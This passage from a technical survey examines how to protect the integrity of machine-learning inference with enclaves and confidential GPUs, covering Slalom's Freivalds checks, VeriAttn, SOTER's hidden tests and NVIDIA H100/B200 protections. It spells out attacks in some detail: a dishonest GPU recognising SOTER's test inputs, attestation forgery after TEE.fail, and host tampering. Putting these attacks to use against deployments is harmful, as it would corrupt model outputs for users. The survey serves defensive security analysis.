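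In 2025, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis's *InferONNX* did something similar with a single enclave. The system splits a model into parts, encrypts them and stores them on disk, then loads and runs them one after another. It adds up the estimated memory needs of successive operations and starts a new part when the total would exceed the enclave's capacity. Operations that are especially slow in an enclave get a part to themselves. SqueezeNet, with 4.8 megabytes of weights, needed three parts, and EfficientNet V2, with 451 megabytes, needed 77.

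Dividing the model reportedly makes inference 1.5 to 4 times faster, but the baseline is an enclave that loads the entire model from disk for every request. The largest model gained most, and the two smallest hardly benefited. Even with the whole model already in memory, EfficientNet V2 took 3.65 times as long in the enclave as outside it, so the divided version is probably still several times slower than unprotected execution. The method also helps little when a single operation is too big for the enclave.

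Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis do not settle whether any speed gained from the newer, larger enclaves would justify their weaker physical protection. They ran their tests on a Core i7-7700, the same processor that Lee and colleagues had used six years earlier, from the Kaby Lake generation that Foreshadow affected. A customer who wants SGX to detect physical tampering still has to use ageing chips like this one and a model that can run in 90 megabytes of memory at a time.

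## Keeping part of the model in the enclave and checking the rest

Premise 5 of the hospital's argument was that everything that determines the output runs inside the protected boundary. That is false for a model that does its arithmetic on an ordinary GPU, because the host controls the GPU. AegisDNN ran some layers there despite this risk and did not check them. An enclave could use the GPU more safely if it could detect a wrong result with much less work than calculating the right one. Premise 5 could then be weaker: everything that determines the output either runs inside the boundary or passes a check there.

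Neural networks suit this approach because most of their computation consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). A typical layer multiplies a matrix of inputs, X, by a matrix of weights, W, to get an output, Y. Between these linear steps, the model applies non-linear functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that these functions made up only about 1.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG16. Their system, Slalom, runs them in the enclave and sends every matrix multiplication to an untrusted GPU.

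### Freivalds' check

To check the GPU's results, Slalom uses a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The GPU returns a matrix Y and claims that Y = XW. The enclave picks a secret list of random numbers, s, and tests whether

Ys = X(Ws)

If Y is correct, the two sides always match. The test takes little computation because the enclave only multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers rather than by another matrix.

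Suppose X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The enclave picks s = (3, 5). It calculates Ws = (45, 61) and then X(Ws) = (167, 379). For the correct Y, Ys is also (167, 379). If the GPU changes the 50 to 51, the second number in Ys becomes 43 × 3 + 51 × 5 = 384. This doesn't match 379, so the enclave rejects the result.

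A wrong answer from the GPU can pass the check only by chance. Let E = Y − XW be the error. The check passes only if every row of E, multiplied by s, gives zero. If Y is wrong, some row of E has a nonzero number, say in position j. Whatever the other numbers in s are, only one value in position j of s makes that row's product zero. If the enclave chose that value from N equally likely possibilities, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/N. With k independent lists, the probability is at most 1/Nᵏ.

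This argument fails if the GPU has access to s. In the example, where s is (3, 5), a GPU with access to s could add 5 to the 43 and subtract 3 from the 50. The second row would become (48, 47), but 48 × 3 + 47 × 5 is still 379, so the enclave would accept two wrong numbers.

As with weights, the enclave has to copy Y into its own memory before checking it. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) offers an optional Slalom-style check that also fixes the claimed result in place before drawing the secret numbers.

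### What the check costs

The weights stay the same between requests, so the enclave can calculate Ws once and store it. For a language model, this avoids a large number of multiplications. One of the large weight matrices in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, measures 14,336 by 4,096. The table gives the number of multiplications needed for that matrix with one secret list.

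| | One token | 1,000 tokens at once |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the product | 58.7 million | 58.7 billion |
| Check it, calculating Ws each time | 58.7 million | 77.2 million |
| Check it with a stored Ws | 18,432 | 18.4 million |

When the model reads a long prompt, even the slower form of the check saves a lot of work. But when it writes its answer one token at a time, calculating Ws from scratch takes as much work as the multiplication, so the enclave gains nothing by using the GPU. With a stored Ws, the check takes about 3,000 times less work than the multiplication.

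Storing Ws also saves memory, because the enclave no longer needs to hold W. For VGG16, Slalom reduced the data in the enclave from about 550 megabytes to 36 megabytes. The enclave must read the correct weights once, when it calculates Ws, and can check their hash at the same time. If the host later gives the GPU different weights, the results will fail the check against Ws.

### Slalom's results

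Freivalds' argument needs exact arithmetic, but models normally use decimal numbers that computers round at every step. Slalom therefore multiplies each weight and input by 256 and rounds it to a whole number. It then calculates in a finite field, which here consists of the whole numbers from 0 up to the prime 2²⁴ − 3. Results wrap around when they reach the prime, so it must be larger than any value the model produces, or wrapping would corrupt the result. The conversion lowered the accuracy of the tested image models by at most about half a percentage point.

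Slalom checks each layer twice, with secret numbers drawn from about a million possible values. For a model with 50 layers, the host has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

Slalom can also hide the user's data from the GPU. Before sending an input x, the enclave adds a list of random numbers, r, which it uses only once. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights, W, and returns (x + r)W. The enclave then subtracts rW, which it calculated in advance, to get xW. The host can still see the weights, so Slalom suits public models or models that belong to the host.

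Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom with a Skylake desktop processor and an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. The table shows how many times faster Slalom was than running the whole model in SGX.

| Model | With checks | With checks and hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, simplified | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNet, five sizes | 6.6 to 14.4 | 4.4 to 9.0 |

The standard version of MobileNet, a model designed to be small enough for phones, had the smallest speedup, at 3.6 times. It does so little arithmetic per layer that checking a result is not much less work than calculating it. VGG16 had the largest speedup, partly because it is too big for an early enclave and would need constant paging if it ran entirely inside one.

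These speed-ups are relative to a very slow baseline. Tramèr and Boneh report that MobileNet processed 16 images a second in the enclave alone and 900 on the unprotected GPU. A speed-up of 3.6 gives about 58 images a second, so the unprotected GPU was still about 16 times faster. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would hardly have helped.

Slalom's integrity also depends on keeping s secret, because an attacker who reads s can make any number of wrong results pass. Foreshadow, which affected the Skylake processor in these tests, could only read an enclave's memory, but that could be enough to defeat Slalom's check. The attacker may need to read only the stored Ws, because they know W and may be able to work out s from the two.

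### Why attention is harder to check

Modern language models are transformers, and much of a transformer is layers with fixed weights, which Slalom's method can check. The exception is attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the queries by the keys to get a score for each pair of tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and the model mixes the values in those proportions.

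Both factors in these multiplications depend on the user's text, so the enclave cannot calculate anything like Ws before the request arrives. For a long prompt, checking from scratch still takes far less work than doing the multiplication. With 6,000 tokens and queries of 128 numbers, calculating the scores takes about 4.6 billion multiplications, while a fresh Freivalds check takes about 38 million.

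The larger problem is the amount of data. Those 6,000 tokens produce 36 million scores, and the model repeats the calculation many times in every layer. In a Slalom-style design, the GPU sends all the scores to the enclave, which applies softmax and returns the results for the next multiplication. Softmax also needs an exponential for each score, which takes much more work than replacing negative numbers with zero.

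Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, measured the effect of splitting the work as Slalom does on four language models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H20 GPU, which they treated as untrusted. For attention alone, the split could be slower than not using the GPU at all. When generating 10,000 tokens, all four models ran slower overall with the split than without the GPU.

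That last result depends partly on the set-up. A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which grows as the model generates text. Chen and colleagues let the GPU hold only 2,000 tokens of this cache, so the Slalom-style system had to keep sending data between the enclave and the GPU. With a single user and a 96-gigabyte GPU, a real server would probably not have needed such a low limit, though a server with many users might.

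### Checking the GPU's attention results

VeriAttn, Chen and colleagues' own system, runs the main attention calculation, including the exponentials, on the GPU while the model processes a prompt, and the protected virtual machine checks the results. VeriAttn does the same while the model generates its answer, until the key-value cache outgrows the GPU's memory. The protected machine then calculates attention for part of the overflow, and the GPU handles the rest.

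The exponentials are decimal numbers that can't be converted to a finite field, so VeriAttn uses a version of Freivalds' check that allows small rounding differences. The two sides of the check only have to match within a tolerance, which the researchers set at twice the largest difference they saw in honest runs.

VeriAttn checks the exponentials using the rule that multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. Suppose two scores are 1 and 2, so the GPU should return e¹ and e². The verifier secretly picks the whole numbers 3 and 2, raises the first result to the power 3 and the second to the power 2, and multiplies them. The logarithm of the product should be 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. This way, the verifier needs only one logarithm for a whole row of scores. It can also calculate the expected total without working out each score, by first multiplying each key by its secret number and adding the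 results.

While the model writes its answer, VeriAttn can store the product of the cached values and its secret list, then add one number for each new token instead of recomputing the whole product.

With Qwen3-14B and a 6,000-token prompt, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, while recalculating them in the protected machine took 2.34 seconds. Across the four models, VeriAttn produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than the protected machine did without a GPU. When generating 10,000 tokens, with the protected machine and the GPU sharing the attention work, it was 2.2 to 3.2 times faster. Chen and colleagues did not compare VeriAttn with an unprotected GPU, so its overhead relative to one is unknown.

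VeriAttn detected all the errors in 1,000 trials of each check and raised no false alarms. But the researchers changed randomly chosen numbers by at least 0.01, whereas a real attacker would look for harmful changes small enough to stay within the tolerance. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary rounding differences never changed the model's preferred next token in their tests, but they did not examine whether an attacker's changes within the same tolerance could have a larger effect.

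VeriAttn does not hide anything from the GPU, so if the hospital used it, the provider could read every letter. Slalom's masking would be hard to add, because it works for one multiplication at a time and VeriAttn is fast only when the GPU runs several steps in a row.

Checking training is harder still, because the weights change at every step and a stored Ws soon goes out of date. Tramèr and Boneh left this problem open. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses it by having the enclave repeat a random sample of the GPU's work. An enclave that repeated 5% of the steps would almost certainly catch a GPU that altered 100 of them, but would have a 95% chance of missing a single altered step.

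### Hidden tests in SOTER and TSQP

An enclave can mix in test inputs whose correct outputs it already has, instead of checking the outputs it will use. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses this method for models that companies install on customers' devices. It hides a layer's weights from the customer by multiplying them all by a secret number, which the enclave later divides out. By default, it sends each suitable layer to the GPU with a probability of 80%. It sends a test input with each real input to a layer on the GPU and shuffles their order.

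The tests have to look like real inputs. If the enclave reused the same few tests, an attacker who controls the GPU could learn to recognise them, return correct answers to them and falsify everything else. But the enclave needs the right answer to each new test, and calculating it on the processor could be up to 30 times slower than on the GPU.

SOTER avoids that calculation by combining outputs the enclave has already calculated. This works because the layers are linear, so the output for a mixture of inputs is the same mixture of their outputs. Before the model starts work, the enclave prepares ten random inputs for each layer that will run on the GPU and calculates their outputs. For each new test, it picks some of the ten, multiplies each by a random number and adds them up. It gets the expected output by multiplying the corresponding stored outputs by the same numbers and adding those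 up.

Shen and colleagues ran SOTER on six models, including VGG19, ResNet152 and a transformer for translation. SOTER's tests accounted for about 10% to 12% of the running time. They detected all 10,000 attacks that randomly altered the weights on the GPU, 99.9% of them in fewer than ten tests. Some wrong answers could therefore reach the user before a test failed, whereas Slalom checks each result before using it.

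None of those 10,000 attacks tried to distinguish the tests from real inputs. Shen and colleagues compared the distances between tests with the distances between ordinary inputs and found similar distributions, which they offer as evidence that an attacker could not tell the two apart.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues published TSQP in 2025 to protect compressed models on small devices. TSQP uses the same kind of test as SOTER, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026).

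### How the GPU can recognise the tests

Saini and colleagues found that mixing the tests does not disguise them. Suppose an enclave stores just two tests, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). If it multiplies the first by a and the second by b, then adds the results, it gets (a, b, 2a + b). The third number is always twice the first plus the second, so an attacker who controls the GPU and works out this rule can recognise every test the enclave makes. The input (4, 1, 3) must be real, because 2 × 4 + 1 is 9, not 3.

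SOTER's tests follow similar rules. Each test is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, but it is always a weighted sum of the same ten lists. The tests therefore all lie in one ten-dimensional subspace, and a real input almost never does.

The GPU doesn't know at first which inputs are tests, but it can find the subspace by watching:

1. It records the inputs from slightly more than ten requests, a shuffled mixture of tests and real data.
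2. It records a second set of the same size from different requests.
3. It works out which lists of numbers it could make by mixing members of the first set and also by mixing members of the second. The real inputs in the two sets have nothing systematic in common, so only the tests' subspace remains. Finding it means solving a system of linear equations.
4. For each new input, it checks whether the input lies in that subspace. If so, it answers correctly, and if not, it can return anything it likes.

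In simulations, the attack never worked with fewer than ten requests in each set and always worked with ten or more. Making each test from a random selection of the stored inputs only made the attacker watch for longer. Storing more inputs also delayed the attacker, since the time needed to find the subspace grew in proportion to the number stored.

Saini and colleagues simulated SOTER's protocol instead of attacking the original software, and they drew the "real" inputs from a normal distribution. Inputs inside a working model resemble one another more than random numbers do, but the attack only requires that they not be exact mixtures of one another, so it probably works on real models too.

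The paper's results for large language models come from a separate attack on secrecy. The target was a version of TransLinkGuard, a system that hides weights by shuffling their order and masks the data it sends to the GPU with noise made by combining ten stored lists of numbers. An attacker who finds the subspace containing the noise can cancel the noise and undo the shuffling. Recovering the secrets of one layer took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for the 405-billion-weight LLaMA-3.1. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B was as accurate as the original on a set of school mathematics problems.

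### Why Slalom can reuse its secret

Saini and colleagues conclude that designers should stop reusing secrets across requests. But Slalom keeps the same secret s for many requests, and this attack doesn't work on it.

Unlike Slalom, SOTER has to send its tests to the GPU. Each test reveals something about the ten stored inputs, and eventually the requests give the GPU the information it needs to defeat the check. Slalom keeps s inside the enclave and sends the GPU only X and W, which don't depend on s, so even a million requests reveal nothing about s.

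The GPU learns whether each answer passed, so a dishonest one could try one wrong answer after another. Over n checks with the same secret s, its chance of success grows by at most a factor of n. With two checks per layer, the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds is about one in a million. An enclave can remove that risk by stopping after the first failure and choosing a new s.

### The cost of fresh randomness

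SOTER could defeat the attack by creating every test from scratch, but the enclave would then have to calculate the right answers itself. For a single token, that takes exactly as much work as processing the user's own input, so using the GPU would save nothing.

Saini and colleagues measured the equivalent overhead for TransLinkGuard's noise, using LLaMA-3 8B on a Xeon server with SGX. With ten stored lists, the enclave needed about 0.7 megabytes of memory and 0.23 milliseconds per layer. With fresh noise, it had to load the whole weight matrix, which raised memory use to 224 megabytes. Each layer took 70 milliseconds, adding more than two seconds to every token over the model's 32 layers. For a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first word of the answer rose from 3.6 to 187 seconds.

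Server enclaves have enough memory for this, so on newer machines the main drawback is the extra time it takes. A trusted server can also prepare single-use noise and send it to the device, but then the device needs a fast, constant network connection.

Saini and colleagues present the choice between speed and security as an open problem. It may well be one for secrecy, since the noise has to be sent to the GPU to hide anything, but Freivalds' check already offers a way to avoid that choice for integrity. For the matrix in these measurements, an enclave would store 18,432 numbers, or about 74 kilobytes, for each secret list, and could reuse them safely. SOTER would have to pass more data through the enclave, because it saves time by letting the GPU run several layers in a row, while Freivalds' check requires the result of each multiplication.

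### Designs that only protect secrecy

Many recent systems that split a language model between an enclave and a GPU are meant to stop people from copying the weights or reading the prompts. They may do this well and still give no protection against a GPU that returns wrong results.

*SLIM*, presented by Wang, Guan and colleagues at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, disguises the weights by mixing and reordering them. Earlier schemes of this type returned to the enclave frequently. In SLIM, the disguised data passes through several layers before it returns, which makes the system up to 13.8 times faster. The design is aimed at weight extraction, and it does not stop the host from corrupting the weights, because an attacker can add random errors to numbers without knowing what they mean. Fewer returns also leave fewer points at which the enclave could check the GPU's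 work.

*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) likewise defends only against model extraction, and it assumes an attacker with ordinary user access, who is much weaker than one with root access. On a LLaMA-2 model cut down to four layers, it produced 8.4 tokens a second, compared with 1.8 for the enclave alone and 17.4 for the GPU alone. These figures need some caution because it is unclear what provided the enclave. The test machine had a 14th-generation Core i9, and Intel removed SGX from that product line three generations earlier.

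*SpliTEE* (2026) protects the user's prompt by adding noise to the data it sends to the GPU and removing the noise's effect from the result inside the TEE. Removing the noise doesn't check the GPU's computation, so if the GPU returns a wrong number, the result is still wrong after the subtraction.

Just keeping data secret from the GPU can take much longer than the GPU's calculation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) timed several methods of disguising data. With one of them, the calculation took 0.24 milliseconds, while disguising the input took 1.0 milliseconds and recovering the output took 7.4. The paper also found that ShadowNet, an earlier system, exposes part of its masking information to the GPU.

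These systems differ from Slalom and VeriAttn in what the enclave does when the GPU returns a wrong number. Slalom rejects it, and VeriAttn rejects it unless the error is within its tolerance. A system without a check passes it to the next layer, and if the enclave then signs the answer, the hospital receives a valid signature on a result that the intended model never produced. A confidential GPU would remove the need to split the model, but according to the VeriAttn paper, few GPUs support confidential computing, especially outside large data centres.

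## Extending the protected boundary to GPUs

A confidential GPU is inside the protected boundary, so nobody has to split the model or check the GPU's results. The idea comes from *Graviton* (2018), in which Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, the part that receives work from the host. They could test the design only in emulation, because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. NVIDIA later built the first commercial version into its Hopper-generation H100 and kept it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

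NVIDIA has published little about the inner workings of its GPU protection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed them for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents.

A confidential GPU works only with a confidential virtual machine, not with an SGX enclave. To use one, the hospital would have to move its program to a server with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP and trust a whole guest operating system.

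### How the GPU joins the virtual machine

The server's operator turns on confidential mode, a setting stored on the GPU's board, and resets the GPU. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks the host's normal access to the protected part of its memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million register addresses of an H100 from the host. About 8% returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, compared with only 1,042 addresses in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 registers do, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them could disturb a calculation, as Intel's voltage control did in Plundervolt.

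Next, the driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the two sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a secret even if the host reads every message between them. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret and use different keys for different kinds of traffic.

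The virtual machine still needs evidence that it is connected to a genuine GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. *EnclaveX* describes how a program in the virtual machine then sends the GPU a random number and receives a signed report that includes the number. The report also contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings.

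The program follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, then downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected hashes and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the GPU will start accepting work.

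The GPU's attestation report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode with the expected firmware, but it doesn't identify the machine learning model. As with SGX, a program in the virtual machine has to check the weights, and the customer has to use the processor's attestation to check that program.

### Sending data through memory the host controls

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver places data for it in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary shared memory that the host can read and overwrite. The data then crosses PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and a GPU, where someone with an interposer could also access it.

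The driver encrypts each message with AES-GCM, which also produces an authentication tag. The GPU checks the tag as it decrypts the message, so it detects any change. Each side also keeps a counter, which it uses in the encryption and increments after each message. If the host resends an old message, the GPU's counter has moved on and the tag no longer matches. The link therefore has the freshness that large server memories lack.

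Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its requests to the GPU's control processor, but not the pointers that show which request comes next. A host could change these pointers to repeat, skip or reorder requests. The signals that indicate when the GPU has finished wiping memory are also unprotected. The researchers describe these gaps as possible partial losses of integrity, and they did not use them to change a model's output. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

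A newer method called trusted I/O would let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. This would remove the bounce buffer and the software that manages it. The B200 was designed for trusted I/O, but Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's release notes for its 590 driver still listed only bounce buffers for both generations.

### One weight matrix from disk to GPU

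The large matrix from LLaMA-3 8B in the previous section has 58.7 million weights, which take up 117 megabytes at 16 bits each. Suppose the hospital's provider stores it in an encrypted file. It reaches the GPU in these steps:

1. **On disk.** A key broker releases the decryption key once it has accepted the processor's and the GPU's attestations. The file's authentication tag exposes any change the host has made, and a hash in the measured program exposes a substituted model.
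2. **In the virtual machine's memory.** The program decrypts the matrix and checks its hash here. The processor stops host software from writing to this memory. A physical attacker might be able to restore old contents after the check, and the processor would not detect it, because neither TDX nor SEV-SNP guarantees freshness.
3. **In the bounce buffer and on the PCIe link.** The driver encrypts the matrix again, this time in pieces. The host can overwrite a piece or send an old one, but the GPU's check of the tag and counter will fail.
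4. **In GPU memory.** The GPU decrypts each piece into its protected region. The firewall blocks the host from writing there. The tags protected only the transfer, so they can't reveal a later change. Error-correcting memory repairs or reports most accidental ones.
5. **During the calculation.** The GPU's compute engines read the matrix for every token. Once an engine has used protected memory, the hardware blocks its access to unprotected memory, so the host can't get it to read substitute weights from there.

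The first three steps happen when the model loads. The matrix may then stay in GPU memory for weeks, and for nearly all of that time its integrity depends on blocking access rather than on cryptography.

Step 3 is also hard for outsiders to verify, because the software that sends weights to the GPU is closed. Gu and colleagues could inspect other kinds of traffic but rated the protection of this path as unknown, although they saw the software request the right encryption keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 17,505 calls to the decryption software on a B200 while 8.25 gibibytes of data came back from the GPU. Those calls handled 8.44 gibibytes in total, so bulk data does seem to go through encryption. Neither group reports altering a piece of data on this path to see whether the receiver rejects it.

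### Differences between the H100 and the B200

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Host access blocked, not encrypted | Host access blocked, probably not encrypted |
| Link to the processor | Encrypted, with authentication tags | Encrypted, with authentication tags |
| NVLink, the link between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one virtual machine | One, or all eight in the server | Up to eight |

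Sources disagree about whether the B200 encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a closely related GPU, adds memory encryption, but no cloud provider offered a confidential B100 at the time. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models on confidential GPUs, says that GPU memory stays unencrypted and that Blackwell instead adds encryption between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they leave memory out of their list of what the hardware encrypts.

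NVIDIA's documents support Tinfoil's account, though not conclusively. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVLink encryption and trusted I/O as new in Blackwell, but never state that the B200 encrypts its memory. They mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", and NVIDIA elsewhere calls workloads on both generations "memory-encrypted", but this wording isn't decisive because the H100 doesn't encrypt its GPU memory. The B200 most likely protects its memory as the H100 does, by blocking access, since NVIDIA would have had little reason to leave memory encryption out of a paper it had updated for Blackwell.

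Unencrypted memory is less of a risk on these GPUs than on a server's main board. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't plug an interposer into a socket. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to reach the connections would probably destroy it, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

The difference in NVLink matters for models that don't fit on one GPU. GPUs that share a model exchange partial results over NVLink, and someone who alters those results can change the model's output without changing its weights. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each, enough for at most 40 billion 16-bit weights. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes, enough for about 91 billion.

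In the H100's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The virtual machine has to take all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, which keeps other customers off the link. A physical attacker could still compromise the data, as a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum confirms in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. The reply adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary, but TEE.fail showed that watching a memory bus costs far less than earlier work had suggested.

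The B200 encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs in hardware, but encryption alone does not guarantee that a GPU will detect altered traffic. Asad and Grunseid say NVLink's integrity is protected too, but they measured speed and assumed the protection works. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

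Rowhammer could in principle bypass the GPU's firewall, because the attacker never writes to the victim's memory. Nothing in step 4 would detect a flipped bit in a weight, unless the error-correcting memory caught it.

Confidential mode makes this attack harder by keeping the attacker off the GPU. The GPUHammer attacker shared a GPU with the victim, but in NVIDIA's confidential modes each GPU belongs to a single virtual machine, so neither the host nor another customer can run code on it. Chatbot users can send text to a model on the GPU, but they can't choose which memory rows the GPU reads. A service that lets customers run their own GPU programs in the same virtual machine as the model would lose this protection.

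The H100 and B200 also use high-bandwidth memory, in which GPUThor reports finding no bit flips. That lowers the risk for now, but nobody has shown that such flips are impossible.

Encrypting the B200's memory without authentication tags would not solve this problem, so for integrity it matters little which account of that memory is correct. For more protection, an operator could periodically hash the weights in GPU memory or use Freivalds' check on some of the results. Hashing would detect a lasting change, but the model might give some wrong answers first.

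### A forged attestation from the processor

The GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine, because the driver that holds the session keys runs there. Whoever controls the virtual machine can send the GPU new weights that are correctly encrypted and have valid tags. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's integrity.

As with SGX, a provider with a stolen Intel attestation key can run the model outside any TEE and forge the processor's quote. The customer will also expect a GPU report, but the provider can get one from a genuine confidential GPU in another computer. The report includes a random number to show that it is new, but the provider can forward that number to the other GPU to sign, so the report doesn't prove that the GPU which signed it is running the model.

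After extracting an Intel key in the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They targeted dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX machines, and tested two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

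NVIDIA's attestation service checks the processor's and the GPU's evidence together, but in this attack both would pass, because the forged processor quote has a valid signature and the other GPU's report is genuine. Tying the two together more closely might not help, because the forger can write whatever the verifier expects into the quote and have the other GPU sign a matching number.

NVIDIA's stated goals include protection against interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory. The GPU can provide this for PCIe, but DDR memory belongs to the processor, and Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks on it from their guarantees. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's paper could wrongly expect the server to protect against DDR interposers.

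An attacker can also take over a genuine virtual machine. Researchers used StackWarp to run their own code in the guest's kernel, where part of NVIDIA's driver also runs. *EnclaveX* describes a simpler route through Kubernetes, which many clouds use to manage programs across machines. A Kubernetes administrator can often open a root command line inside a confidential virtual machine without exploiting a hardware flaw. *EnclaveX* proposes attesting the application separately, giving decryption keys only to that application, and disabling memory dumps in the guest.

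### Who runs models on confidential GPUs

Apple announced the most prominent deployment in June 2026. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, and had previously run only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, some of its largest models now run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

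Apple supplements confidential computing with a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. If its devices accept only machines in that ledger, a key stolen from any other server would be useless, much as with TEE Anchor. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to impersonate such a component. These measures address the forgery that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated.

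Apple presents this system as a way to protect privacy. Its requirements include keeping no user data after a request and giving administrators no special access while the system runs. Apple uses integrity checks to support that goal. Its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple promises to publish the program files for inspection. Apple doesn't mention the model's weights in the announcement, so it is unclear whether an outsider could confirm which model produced an answer.

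Google puts slightly more weight on integrity. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, their account of the Apple project, that confidential computing provides "verifiable integrity and isolation", although they too stress privacy. Google also sells the technology to other customers. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, and general availability of H100s in Confidential Space, a service that lets organisations pool data without showing it to one another. They mention data integrity once, but most of the benefits they list concern privacy.

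Lugani and Narjala write that the RTX PRO 6000 machines use AMD SEV, but do not say whether this is SEV-SNP. The original SEV protected only confidentiality. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. A customer worried about tampering should therefore check the attestation to see which version the machine uses.

NVIDIA states integrity as a goal more directly than the cloud operators do. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that one of the design's main aims, alongside secrecy, is to prevent the host from altering code or data. Among companies that run models for others, 0G makes the strongest claim, that execution is untampered, though the owners of its machines may be able to open them.

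Google has also released open-source software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device and sends it only to a server that has passed attestation. Lugani and Narjala explain that this lets the user be confident the server is running an authorised workload. A hospital using the software would still need that workload to check the model's weights, because otherwise its encrypted letters could go to the wrong model.

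## Why large language models can cost more inside CPU enclaves

An SGX enclave cannot include a GPU, so the hospital's server has to do all of the model's arithmetic on its processor. Early results with this approach were discouraging. TensorSCONE lost about two-thirds of its speed with a model far smaller than today's language models. The argument that enclaves suit such models especially badly has four premises:

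1. The weights don't fit in the enclave's protected memory, so the machine constantly moves them in and out.
2. A dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, reads all of them from memory each time, so memory protection slows every step.
3. A model too big for one processor has to send data to another over an encrypted link.
4. A CPU enclave cannot use a GPU.

Therefore, the overhead is especially large for large language models.

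Paging, memory protection and the link between processors can all make a model run slower in an enclave than on the same machine without one. The model also loses the use of the GPU, which would remain a disadvantage even if the enclave itself slowed nothing down.

### Paging a model through a small enclave

A model with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, or about 3.4 million pages of 4 kilobytes. The original SGX had 128 megabytes of protected memory, of which programs could use about 96, so less than 1% of the model would fit at once. The layers run in order for each token, and by the time the first layer is needed again, later layers have replaced it in protected memory. Nearly every page therefore has to be loaded again for every token.

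Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Regaining Lost Seconds*, give the cost of fetching one missing page. The processor leaves the enclave, which takes about 10,000 clock cycles. The operating system then calls the instruction that loads the page, which takes about 44,000. Returning to the enclave takes another 10,000. The total is 60,000 to 64,000 cycles, compared with about 2,000 for a missing page in an ordinary program. On their 3.5-gigahertz processor, the upper figure gives:

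3.4 million pages × 64,000 cycles ÷ 3.5 billion cycles per second ≈ 62 seconds per token

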